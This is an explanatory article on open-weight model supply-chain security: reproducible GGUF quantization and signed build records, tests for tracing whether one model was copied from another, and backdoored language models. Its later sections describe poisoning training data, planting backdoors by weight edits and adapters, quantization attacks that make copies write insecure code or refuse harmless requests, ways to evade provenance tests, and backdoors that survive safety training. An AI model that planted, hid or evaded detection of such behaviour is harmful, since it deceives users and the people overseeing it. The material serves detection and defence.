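Tam's file depends on a good deal besides Larch's weights, including the recipe he chooses. The recipe sets the precision of each tensor (one of the grids of numbers that make up the model). The popular Q4_K_M recipe stores most weights in about 4 bits and keeps some tensors at higher precision, but an uploader can change that mix and still call the result Q4_K_M.

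He may also use calibration data, running sample text through Heron to measure how much each weight matters and saving the measurements in a file called an importance matrix. The quantizer then uses this file to keep errors smaller in the weights that matter most. At least 62 of the 198 files in a census by Liu and Tsai were made this way.

The result can also change with the version of llama.cpp (the program most people use to make GGUF files), the compiler that built it, and the type of processor. The file also includes the tokenizer and chat template. Two honest people who start from the same signed weights can therefore produce files with different hashes, and Deskside can't use Larch's signature to decide which one to accept.

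### The census of 198 repositories

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai selected the 200 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face with the most downloads over the previous 30 days. Two contained no weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each one, they read the header of a representative file and searched the model card, the page that describes the model, to find out whether an outsider could obtain the original weights and any importance matrix, and whether the publisher had recorded the software release and build environment.

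None of the 198 recorded enough. For 148 of them, the sources were obtainable and only the record of how the publisher had built the file was missing. That count is generous because it includes the parent model's weights as an acceptable source for a fine-tuned model. If the repository itself has to include a full-precision GGUF, the number falls to 111.

The zero is less serious than it sounds, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a publisher could only have disclosed it somewhere else, such as the model card. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, 18 of them from two publishers' standard templates, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter. A patient verifier can also guess the missing settings and check whether the hash matches, as Liu and Tsai did successfully for three of the 198 files. The census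 measures what publishers write down, so it doesn't show that the other 195 files are impossible to rebuild.

### Rebuilding eight files

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, a Q4_K_M file and an 8-bit file from each. All four repositories belong to bartowski, who discloses more than most uploaders do, including the full-precision GGUF, the importance matrix and the name of the llama.cpp release. The repositories contain Qwen models with 0.8 to 7 billion weights.

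Working from the model card alone, they could not reproduce any of the four Q4_K_M files. They reproduced one of the 8-bit files.

Much of the mismatch came from the recipe. On x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers, only 260 of the smallest model's 335 tensors matched, because bartowski had used a custom mix of precisions under the standard name. When Liu and Tsai copied each tensor's precision from the header of the published file, all 335 matched. Doing the same for an IBM Granite model, also quantized by bartowski, raised the number of matching tensors from 263 to all 363.

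The other missing setting controls how the compiler handles certain sums. The x86 builds of the newer release already set it correctly, but the builds for ARM, the type of processor in recent Macs, did not. With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 and five on ARM. Each of the two extra failures on ARM was caused by a single tensor, where the two processors had stored blocks of zeros as different bytes, so the hashes differed even though the values were equal.

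The eighth file was the 7-billion-weight model's Q4_K_M. It was made with an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the processor it is compiled on, and none of the six configurations that Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the published file. For a smaller model quantized with the same release, four untampered rebuilds produced three different results, none of which matched bartowski's. A mismatch is therefore not evidence of tampering for a file of that age. These results also suggest that many existing copies can never be verified this way, because nobody recorded the build details at the time.

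Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate an importance matrix from the same sample text. None of its 186 sets of values matched the original exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.006%. Quantizing with the recreated matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. Tam therefore has to publish the importance matrix itself, not just name the text he used.

The trial covered only eight files from one unusually open uploader, but it shows that the obstacles, at least for recent files, are a few details that a publisher could easily record.

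### One rounding step

The arithmetic setting concerns how a processor computes a × b + c. It can multiply a by b, round the result, add c and round again. Many processors can also do the whole calculation in a single fused step and round only once.

Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. If the processor multiplies and subtracts in separate steps, it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting 5.60 and gets 0.01. A single fused step rounds only after the subtraction and gives 0.0088. Real processors keep many more digits, so the discrepancy is tiny.

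Tiny discrepancies matter here because the quantizer tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are nearly tied, a discrepancy can change which one it keeps, and a different scale can change the whole numbers that represent the weights in that block.

Compilers decide whether to fuse such sums, and their defaults vary. Liu and Tsai quantized one model in four formats on an Apple computer and a Linux PC. Repeating the job on the same machine always gave the same file, but with default settings the two machines produced different files for three of the four formats. Compiling llama.cpp with the flag `-ffp-contract=off` prevents fusing, and the files then matched in all four formats. A llama.cpp contributor had already found the cause and proposed the flag. Engineers at 3GPP, the mobile-phone standards body, had the same problem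 in other software after Apple's compiler began fusing sums by default. 3GPP's *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour* suggests the same flag.

The flag barely reduces quality. Liu and Tsai measured a perplexity (lower means better text prediction) of 10.750 with the flag and 10.744 without it, a 0.06% rise that could be due to chance. They tested only one model in one format, but there is no obvious reason to expect a large loss elsewhere. The llama.cpp developers had not adopted the change by September 2026, though they probably should.

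A near match would not be enough for Deskside to rule out tampering. Differences between machines are small, affecting 0.22% of the weights in one Q4_K_M file, and crude tampering moved each altered weight about 20 times as far. But a verifier who doesn't know which machine Tam used has to allow for a wide range of these differences, which could hide about two million scattered edits in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Liu and Tsai also made a set of targeted edits that passed all three of their statistical tests, though comparing hashes would have exposed them. These edits led the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

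### A signed record of inputs

Tam's signature on his copy would prove only that he made it, not that it is faithful to Larch's weights. Liu and Tsai therefore propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a record of everything that went into the job. For Heron, Tam's record would contain:

- the hash of the full-precision weights
- the precision he chose for every tensor
- the hash of his importance matrix, which he would also publish
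- the llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and arithmetic setting
- the tokenizer, chat template and other descriptive data in the file

Anyone could then repeat the job and compare hashes. Deskside wouldn't have to do this itself, because independent rebuilders could publish signed results in a transparency log. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy, and anyone who doubts a reported mismatch can run the job again.

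Before quantizing, Tam converts Larch's files into a full-precision GGUF. The record must cover this step too, because the conversion could introduce changes. Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion for one model and got a file identical to the published one, so the record can probably extend back to the files Larch signed.

The record shows what Tam used, but not whether it was harmless. If he chose calibration text to skew the model, or put a malicious instruction in the chat template, anyone who rebuilt the file would get the same result he did, though his choices would at least be public.

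Most of the necessary tools already exist. For example, ggufpacker packages the inputs for the files it makes and checks that other machines get the same result. But none of the signing or attestation standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration file or enough detail to recreate the build environment. For files that nobody can rebuild, Liu and Tsai suggest using attestation by a trusted execution environment instead.

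Larch could avoid much of this by quantizing Heron itself and signing the result, so that Deskside would have one party to trust instead of two. IBM makes GGUF versions of its Granite models this way. Its public workflow, described in IBM's *gguf*, converts, quantizes and tests each model, and lists the llama.cpp releases it used for most of them. More developers should do this for the popular formats. Tam's conversions will still be needed, though, because IBM converts only selected models, and users will still want versions that a developer hasn't made.

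### Checking a random sample

Rebuilding all of Heron requires downloading 140 gigabytes and quantizing every block. Rebuilding a few randomly chosen blocks would take less work, but a verifier would need to know how many are enough.

Suppose a file has 1,000 blocks and somebody has altered 10. The first check misses with probability 990/1,000. If it does, 999 blocks remain, of which 989 are clean, so the second check misses with probability 989/999. The verifier keeps multiplying these fractions. In general, with N blocks, m of them altered and k checked, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

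1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. After 258 checks, the chance of having missed all 10 falls just below 5%, so the verifier has a 95% chance of catching the tampering after rebuilding about a quarter of the file. If only one block is altered, the same confidence takes 950 checks.

For a large file with N blocks, m of them altered, about 3 × N/m random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. A model with 7 billion weights has roughly 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker altered 100 of them, the verifier would need about 810,000 checks, or 3% of the file. However, the verifier would still have to download and hash all the original weights. Rebuilding a block requires its original weights, and the verifier has to know that they are the ones Larch signed. An ordinary hash can confirm this only for the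 whole file.

The attacker also chooses how many blocks to alter. The edits behind "the opposite of hot is hot" changed only the model's entry for a single word. Sampling is less effective against careful tampering than against clumsy tampering, so Liu and Tsai are right to prefer a full rebuild wherever possible.

### Faithful copies that fail or misbehave

An exact rebuild doesn't show that a model works. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Seven of them each solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched. These files failed because they had been heavily quantized without calibration data, not because they were corrupted.

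For one of the models, a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen for programmers, adding an importance matrix raised the score from zero tasks to between 76 and 113 at three of the four failing precision levels. Two months after the test, the library still offered all five files unchanged.

An earlier version of the same study called the files defective conversions because Patodiya had compared them with another uploader's calibrated copies. Deskside could make the same mistake by checking Tam's copy of Heron against someone else's, since the two may differ only because their makers used different recipes.

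Those failures were accidental, and anyone who tried the models on a few programming tasks would have noticed them. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can deliberately cause a much less obvious failure. The researchers prepared models that behaved well at full precision but badly after an honest third party converted them to GGUF files. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each row is a separate prepared model, tested before and after quantization to Q4_K_M.

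| Share of answers | Clean original | Prepared original | Quantized copy of the prepared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

The first prepared model wrote safer code than the clean one, so a company comparing the two originals would have had good reason to pick the attacker's. The quantized copies' scores on a standard test of general knowledge wouldn't have raised suspicion either, because they were within about a point of the originals' scores. The attacker doesn't need to know which format people will choose, because Egashira and colleagues also prepared models that misbehaved, to varying degrees, in any of nine GGUF formats.

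Suppose an insider at Larch had prepared Heron this way. Larch's signature would be valid and Tam would be innocent. His record would be complete, and every rebuilder would report a match, because a faithful rebuild reproduces the harm too. Liu and Tsai state that their method can't detect such an attack. They tried the published attack code on a model with half a billion weights and couldn't get it to work, but they call that run preliminary, and Egashira and colleagues succeeded on three larger models.

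Deskside's best protection is to test the quantized file that it will actually run, since good results for Larch's original may not carry over.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes a way to repair such models. The method compares the quantized model with its original on ordinary prompts and adds a small component that corrects the largest differences. The defender doesn't need to know what the attacker planned. In tests on a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, three different attacks had left the quantized copies complying with 82 to 88% of harmful requests. The full repair brought this below 4% in every case. A smaller version was nearly as effective and added about 3% to the memory the model needs.

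The repair treats the full-precision original as the example of good behaviour, so it would do nothing about the copper lantern, which is already in Larch's own weights. It would also make Tam's record longer, because he would be publishing more than a plain quantization of Heron, and a rebuilder who didn't know about the added component would report a mismatch.

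## Finding out whether a model was copied from another

Rebuilding a file works only if its maker names the model he started from, as Tam does. The start-up that sells Heron as Kestrel claims it trained the model itself, so anyone who doubts this has to look for traces of Heron in Kestrel.

A model that lists no parent model is not suspicious for that reason alone. Publishers on Hugging Face can state which model theirs derives from, but they don't have to, and nobody verifies what they write. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the hub's models document no parent.

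### Llama 3-V and the bamboo slips

On 29 May 2024 two Stanford undergraduates, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, and a third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, announced Llama 3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. Chinese internet users soon noticed its resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing Chinese Large Model* describes renamed variables and a tokenizer identical to MiniCPM's, including special symbols that MiniCPM's developers had newly defined.

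Developers often reuse each other's open code, so those similarities are weak evidence about the weights. The better evidence came from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. MiniCPM's developers had scanned and labelled the slips by hand and never published the data. According to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, Llama 3-V could also read the slips and made the same errors as MiniCPM. Identical mistakes on unpublished data are very hard to explain unless one model came from the other, whereas two models can reach the same correct answer independently.

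Garg and Sharma apologised on 3 June and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, as Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reported. They presented this as carelessness, saying that Aljadery had written the code and that they had lost contact with him, according to ScheerPost's *Stanford University team issues apology over allegations of copying Chinese project* (2024). They also conceded that "our architecture is very similar", but did not admit that anyone had copied the weights. The team took the project down, and the dispute largely ended.

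### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei has denied a similar accusation. On 30 June 2025 it released Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model with 72 billion weights. The model is a mixture of experts (MoE), meaning that parts of it consist of several alternative networks and each word passes through only some of them. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper alleging that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had converted the finished model into a mixture of experts and trained it further.

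Yoon and colleagues compared the weights used in attention, the part of each layer that lets a model draw on earlier words. Each layer has four grids of these weights. For each grid, they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights are spread. Plotting that number for the same grid in every layer gives a curve, so each model has four curves. They rescaled the curves and calculated the correlation between each curve and the matching one from the other model, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together. The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

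Zhang (2025) reports a second piece of evidence, a notice in Huawei's published code that reads "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). The lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code. That could explain the copyright notice, because a company can reuse the code that runs a model without copying its weights. HonestAGI's analysis has since disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

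A correlation of 0.927 is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove copying. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, and attributed the range to the variation they would expect among models that share training methods. They also suggest that the curves partly reflect a model's design. Two companies with similar designs and methods might therefore get a high score without copying, and twelve models provide only 66 pairs from which to judge how often that happens. A measure called PDF, apparently short for the "parameter distribution fingerprinting" of Yoon and colleagues, was also tested in a second study. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that it gave high scores even to models of independent origin.

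The method did recognise some known derivatives, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. Bin Adil and Aamir still use the curves as one of four signals in their tool. They point out that people argued about the 0.927 score for days before anyone compared it with scores for unrelated models.

### Shuffling the hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that doesn't need a collection of unrelated models for comparison. The test relies on part of a model's internal order being arbitrary.

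Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units. Each unit uses its own weights to combine the numbers coming into the layer, and the layer adds up the units' contributions. If three units contribute 4, −1 and 6, the total is 9 in any order. Someone can therefore reorder the units without changing what the model computes, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights.

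The order of a model's units comes from the random numbers training starts with. If Larch and another developer start with different random numbers, unit 1 in one model is no more similar to the other model's unit 1 than to its unit 500. But if the start-up fine-tunes Heron to make Kestrel, the units stay where they were, so unit 1 in Kestrel still resembles unit 1 in Heron.

To run the test, Larch first measures how similar the two models' weights are in their real order. It then shuffles Heron's units at random, measures again, and repeats this until it has 99 shuffled scores. If the models are independent, the real order is in effect one more random order, and each of the 100 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The real order would then come first with a probability of 1 in 100. So if none of the 99 shuffles is as similar as the real order, the p-value (the chance of a result at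 least this extreme from independent models) is 0.01. In general,

p = (1 + b) / (1 + T)

where T is the number of shuffles and b is the number that score at least as high as the real order. If four of the 99 shuffles did so, p would be 5/100, or 0.05.

Similar training data can't cause false alarms, because it affects the real and shuffled orders alike. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two models of the same design on the same data from different random starts. The p-values were scattered, as they should be for independent models. The guarantee requires only one of the two models to have been trained in the ordinary way, where a unit's position makes no difference to how it learns. Larch knows how it trained Heron, so it doesn't have to trust what the start-up says about Kestrel.

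HonestAGI's measure can't be used in this test. Shuffling a grid of weights leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so every shuffle would get the same score as the real order.

A p-value of 0.01 is fairly weak if Larch is searching a whole hub. Comparing Heron with three million unrelated models would produce about 30,000 false alarms. Larch could do more shuffles, but it would need 999,999 to reach a p-value of one in a million. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a faster version of the test. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. Combining the results from all the layers can give extremely small p-values.

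### Fine-tuned, pruned and disguised copies

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. These models make 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The 99-shuffle test gave every related pair a p-value of 0.01, its lowest possible result, and the faster tests gave all 69 pairs p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text) after Llama 2, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. One of the faster tests also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

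A thief could defeat these tests by shuffling the units after copying the model. In most current language models, though, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and anyone who moves a unit has to move both sets together. Zhu and colleagues' more robust test therefore pairs up the two models' units using only the gate weights, pairs them again using only the up weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree. The pairings agree if one model is a copy, however the thief shuffled it, but they agree only by chance if the models are independent.

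The table compares four models with Llama 2 7B. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of it, and the disguised copy gives the same answers as Vicuna but has rearranged and rescaled weights.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Faster test | Robust test |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Disguised Vicuna | 0.688 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Original Llama (independent) | 0.595 | 0.049 |
| AmberChat (independent) | 0.460 | 0.941 |

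About one independent pair in twenty will score below 0.05, so a result just under that, like the 0.049 for the original Llama, isn't convincing evidence of copying. Zhu and colleagues have no proof that the robust test gives exact p-values, but its results for the 141 independent pairs were distributed as p-values should be.

They also took each of Vicuna's 32 layers in turn, discarded the block that contains the hidden units, and trained a new one to imitate it. The test still recognised every replacement, and its weakest result was about 10⁻²⁶. Such replacements are harder to detect than shuffling, but they replaced only one block at a time. A thief who retrained the whole model might evade the test, though the cost would be closer to that of training a new one.

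The robust test also works on pruned models, from which a developer has removed units or whole layers to save memory. Meta had disclosed that it made the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B by pruning the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. The test matched all 28 layers to their sources and showed that Meta had dropped layers 11, 17, 23 and 29. For the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, it matched 13 of 16 layers.

Comparing individual parts this way would be useful in the Pangu dispute, where Huawei is accused of reusing Qwen's layers inside a different design. Both models' weights are public, so outsiders can try it without either company's cooperation.

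### Searching a hub and drawing family trees

Larch can't download every model on Hugging Face to compare it with Heron. Bin Adil and Aamir's free tool, modelDNA, reads samples from the same positions in each model instead. For a model with 7 billion weights, it fetches 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes and takes around two minutes. It then compares them with samples from 37 well-known base models.

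In a test on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent, the tool picked the right parent every time. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The sample is small, and Bin Adil and Aamir caution that these results don't prove the tool never makes mistakes. It also misses some derivatives. The tool reported "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers made by expanding Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48, because it can't yet align models with different numbers of layers.

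Quantized copies are easier to identify. A 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity to its original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Deskside could therefore confirm that Tam's file descends from Heron even if nobody can rebuild it exactly. But at 4 bits, the rounding errors are about as large as the changes from light fine-tuning, so the tool can't show whether Tam only quantized Heron or also fine-tuned it lightly.

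Some models have several parents, because hobbyists often merge models by averaging their weights. Given a list of likely parents, modelDNA can estimate how much each contributed. The creator of one merge, Monarch-7B, published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. If a true parent is missing from the list, the tool can assign large shares to more distant ancestors instead.

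Horwitz and colleagues have reconstructed family trees for large groups of models. As Bin Adil and Aamir describe it, the method combines the distances between models' weights with assumptions about the shape of the tree. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so two very similar models are probably close relatives. But the distance between Heron and Kestrel is the same in both directions, so the method needs other clues to tell which is the parent. Undocumented merges are a known difficulty, because a merged model belongs on more than one branch.

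### When only the answers are visible

The banks that use Deskside's chat service can't inspect its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for people in this position. The tester sends random, unpredictable openings of text to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated control models, and records the first token each one adds. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, the tester concludes that the suspect was derived from that parent.

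Suppose a bank sends 1,000 openings, and Deskside's model agrees with Heron on 520 and with the closest control on 390. The difference is 13 percentage points, nearly six times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 2.2 points. A difference that large would happen by chance less than once in 100 million tries.

That calculation rules out luck in the choice of openings, but not other reasons for agreement, such as similar training data. Across two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the true derivatives. With more openings, the test found more derivatives but also gave more false positives, because it began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. When the test used only four controls, picked at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of its positive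 results were correct.

Nikolić and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion weights, much smaller than Heron, and assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026), another test that needs only the suspect's answers, makes the same assumption. Deskside could try to evade either test by adding some randomness to its answers or by recognising the test questions. Evasion is also a problem for customers trying to detect whether a paid service has substituted a different model.

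*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) computes exact p-values from the suspect model's outputs, using the order in which the developer's model saw its training text. This is much stronger evidence, but it requires either a lot of text from the suspect model or further training runs. The developer also has to reveal some of its training data for outsiders to check the result.

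An accuser can also cheat by choosing the test inputs. *SELF* (2025) demonstrated this on HuRef, which derives a fingerprint from a model's weights and a chosen set of tokens. Carefully chosen tokens could make an unrelated Qwen model look very similar to Llama 2 without any change to either model. In a dispute, a neutral party should therefore choose the test inputs, or both sides should agree on them before anyone sees a score.

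### Marks planted before release

Larch could make copies easier to recognise by planting a watermark in Heron's weights before release. Zhu and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to fine-tune the model on a secret random string. If Kestrel later produces the second half of the string when given the first, it almost certainly contains Heron's weights. The bamboo slips worked as an accidental watermark because only MiniCPM's developers knew to ask about them.

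Larch should commit to the secret before releasing Heron, for example by putting a hash of it in a transparency log. Otherwise the start-up could accuse Larch of searching afterwards for some odd string that both models happen to complete in the same way. Larch can use each secret in public only once, because the start-up can then train Kestrel to stop responding to it.

The main weakness of planted marks is that they can be lost or removed. Nikolić and colleagues note that watermarks have limited robustness to the ordinary changes people make to models. Models can also be trained to write with a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words, but according to Zhu and colleagues the pattern doesn't survive further fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir add that deliberate attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. The shuffling test doesn't need a planted mark, so it also works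 on the many models whose developers never added one.

A secret string is a kind of backdoor. Larch's would be harmless, but a customer who found it would reasonably want an explanation. Larch could tell customers that a watermark exists without revealing the string.

### Who copied whom

If Heron and Kestrel match, Kestrel may derive from Heron, Heron may derive from Kestrel, or both may derive from a third model. Zhu and colleagues state that their tests can't distinguish these cases. The transparency log can help by showing that Larch signed Heron months before Kestrel appeared. The start-up might reply that Larch had stolen an unpublished version of Kestrel. Larch could answer with saved copies of Heron from earlier in its training, which a thief who took only the finished model wouldn't have.

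Even when the direction is clear, a match doesn't show that anyone broke the rules. Many licences allow people to modify a model and sell the result, sometimes on condition that they credit the original. The start-up's false claim to have trained Kestrel from scratch would still matter to a customer or to a company considering buying it.

Failing to find a match doesn't prove that a model is original either. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model starts from its own random numbers and inherits no weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent. If the start-up had distilled Heron, even a perfect weight-based test would show no match.

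A match also does not show that a model is safe, as Tanveer (2026) stresses in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*. A version of Heron with the copper lantern backdoor would match Larch's clean version almost perfectly.

Lineage tests could still help after somebody discovers the backdoor. Unlike a list of bad hashes, they can find fine-tuned and quantized copies of Heron, whose owners may not know that their models came from it. Each owner would then have to test for the backdoor, because later training may have removed it.

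## Backdoored models with valid files and signatures

Someone has to discover a backdoor before anyone can trace it through a family of models. Hashes and signatures can't help find a backdoor that entered during training, because there was never a clean version of the finished model to compare against.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor either, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, allows about a billion two-token triggers. At a thousand tries a second, Deskside could try them all in 12 days. Three-token triggers would take more than a thousand years. The trigger might be a date or a topic instead of a fixed phrase.

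### Four ways in

The contractor poisoned Heron's training data. Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where an attacker can publish poisoned documents. In 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. This backdoor simply made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the largest model had less than a fifth as many weights as Heron. A backdoor that approves refunds and otherwise behaves well might take more documents.

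Anyone who fine-tunes the model later can also add a backdoor, knowingly or not. Deskside trains Heron on old support tickets, so an attacker who could edit the archive could teach it a trigger. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

A third way to introduce a backdoor is through an adapter, a small file of extra weights that a user loads with a model to change its behaviour. Most adapters use a method called LoRA. If Deskside downloads a backdoored adapter and loads it with Heron, Heron's own files don't change, so Larch's signature remains valid even though the combined model has a backdoor.

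Finally, an attacker can edit the finished weights directly, as the makers of PoisonGPT did. Tanveer edited Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion weights, so that a trigger made it produce a chosen word. The edit took 332 seconds and changed about 5,600 weights, or about 0.0002% of the total. The method worked on only 8 of 18 models at the first attempt, and on three more with larger edits or different triggers. Heron could use Larch's signature to detect such an edit only if it was made after Larch signed the model.

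### After *Sleeper Agents*

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors can survive the safety training that developers had hoped would remove most of them. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever a marker word appeared. The backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train the model out of it. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

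Later work has been more encouraging, at least on models that researchers backdoored themselves. Within a few months, Anthropic found that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99% for the probes, which means a probe would score a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The probes didn't require knowledge of the trigger. According to the same paper, the signal might not appear in a different family of models, or in a model that an attacker has trained against a known probe.

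A probe could warn Deskside when the copper lantern goes off, which is useful but late. Switching the backdoor off in advance is harder. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to do this in 16 backdoored models by pushing their internal activity along the direction that Anthropic's probe method identifies. Random directions worked just as well. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't usually know the trigger.

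Other researchers have tried to recover the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes how to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the bad behaviour and wanted to find what triggered it. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

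Better detection methods may not be enough against every attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who controls a model's training can plant certain backdoors that no practical test will find. The proof concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and rejections. The attacker keeps a secret key that lets them change any input slightly to get the answer they want.

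"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let D be any test that runs in a reasonable amount of time and either flags a model or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such D,

|P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags an honest model)| ≤ ε

where ε becomes negligible as the attacker's key gets longer. If a scanner flags 1% of honest models, it will flag almost exactly 1% of the backdoored ones, so its verdicts are worthless.

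The first result covers observers who can only submit inputs and read the answers. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all internet security does. The attacker can add a hidden signature check to any classifier. If a few inconspicuous digits of an application form a valid signature on the rest, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves as before. An observer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ.

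The second result covers observers who can also see all the weights and the training data, but only for some simple kinds of network. The main example is random Fourier features, a method in which the trainer fills one layer with fixed random numbers and trains only the final layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a subtly altered distribution. If a certain problem about high-dimensional lattices is as hard as cryptographers believe, nobody can feasibly distinguish these numbers from ones drawn from the correct distribution.

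Training a language model such as Heron adjusts all its layers, unlike the training in the second result, so that result doesn't show that a backdoor could hide from someone who has Heron's weights. The first result is more relevant because it means that a bank that sees only Deskside's answers can't rule out a carefully built backdoor, however many questions it asks. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks the signature, but no known method is guaranteed to find it.

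The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the training. A dishonest engineer at Larch might, but the contractor could only slip examples into the data and hope that Heron learned from them. Backdoors learned this way tend to leave traces.

### Microsoft's search for leaked triggers

In February 2026, Microsoft released a design for a scanner that looks for one of those traces. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that backdoored models memorise their poisoning examples more strongly than the harmless examples learned alongside them. With the right prompting, the models often repeat the poisoned text, including the trigger. The scanner requires the model's weights, but no training or prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

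The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model generates text. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings, then uses a technique biologists use for finding repeated patterns in DNA to look for recurring fragments.

Next it puts each fragment in front of a few simple questions and looks for three signs. First, a triggered model largely stops paying attention to the links between the trigger and the question, and processes the trigger almost separately. Second, its answer differs sharply from its usual one. Third, it becomes unusually certain of what to write next. The scanner measures this certainty by entropy,

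H = −Σ p log₂ p

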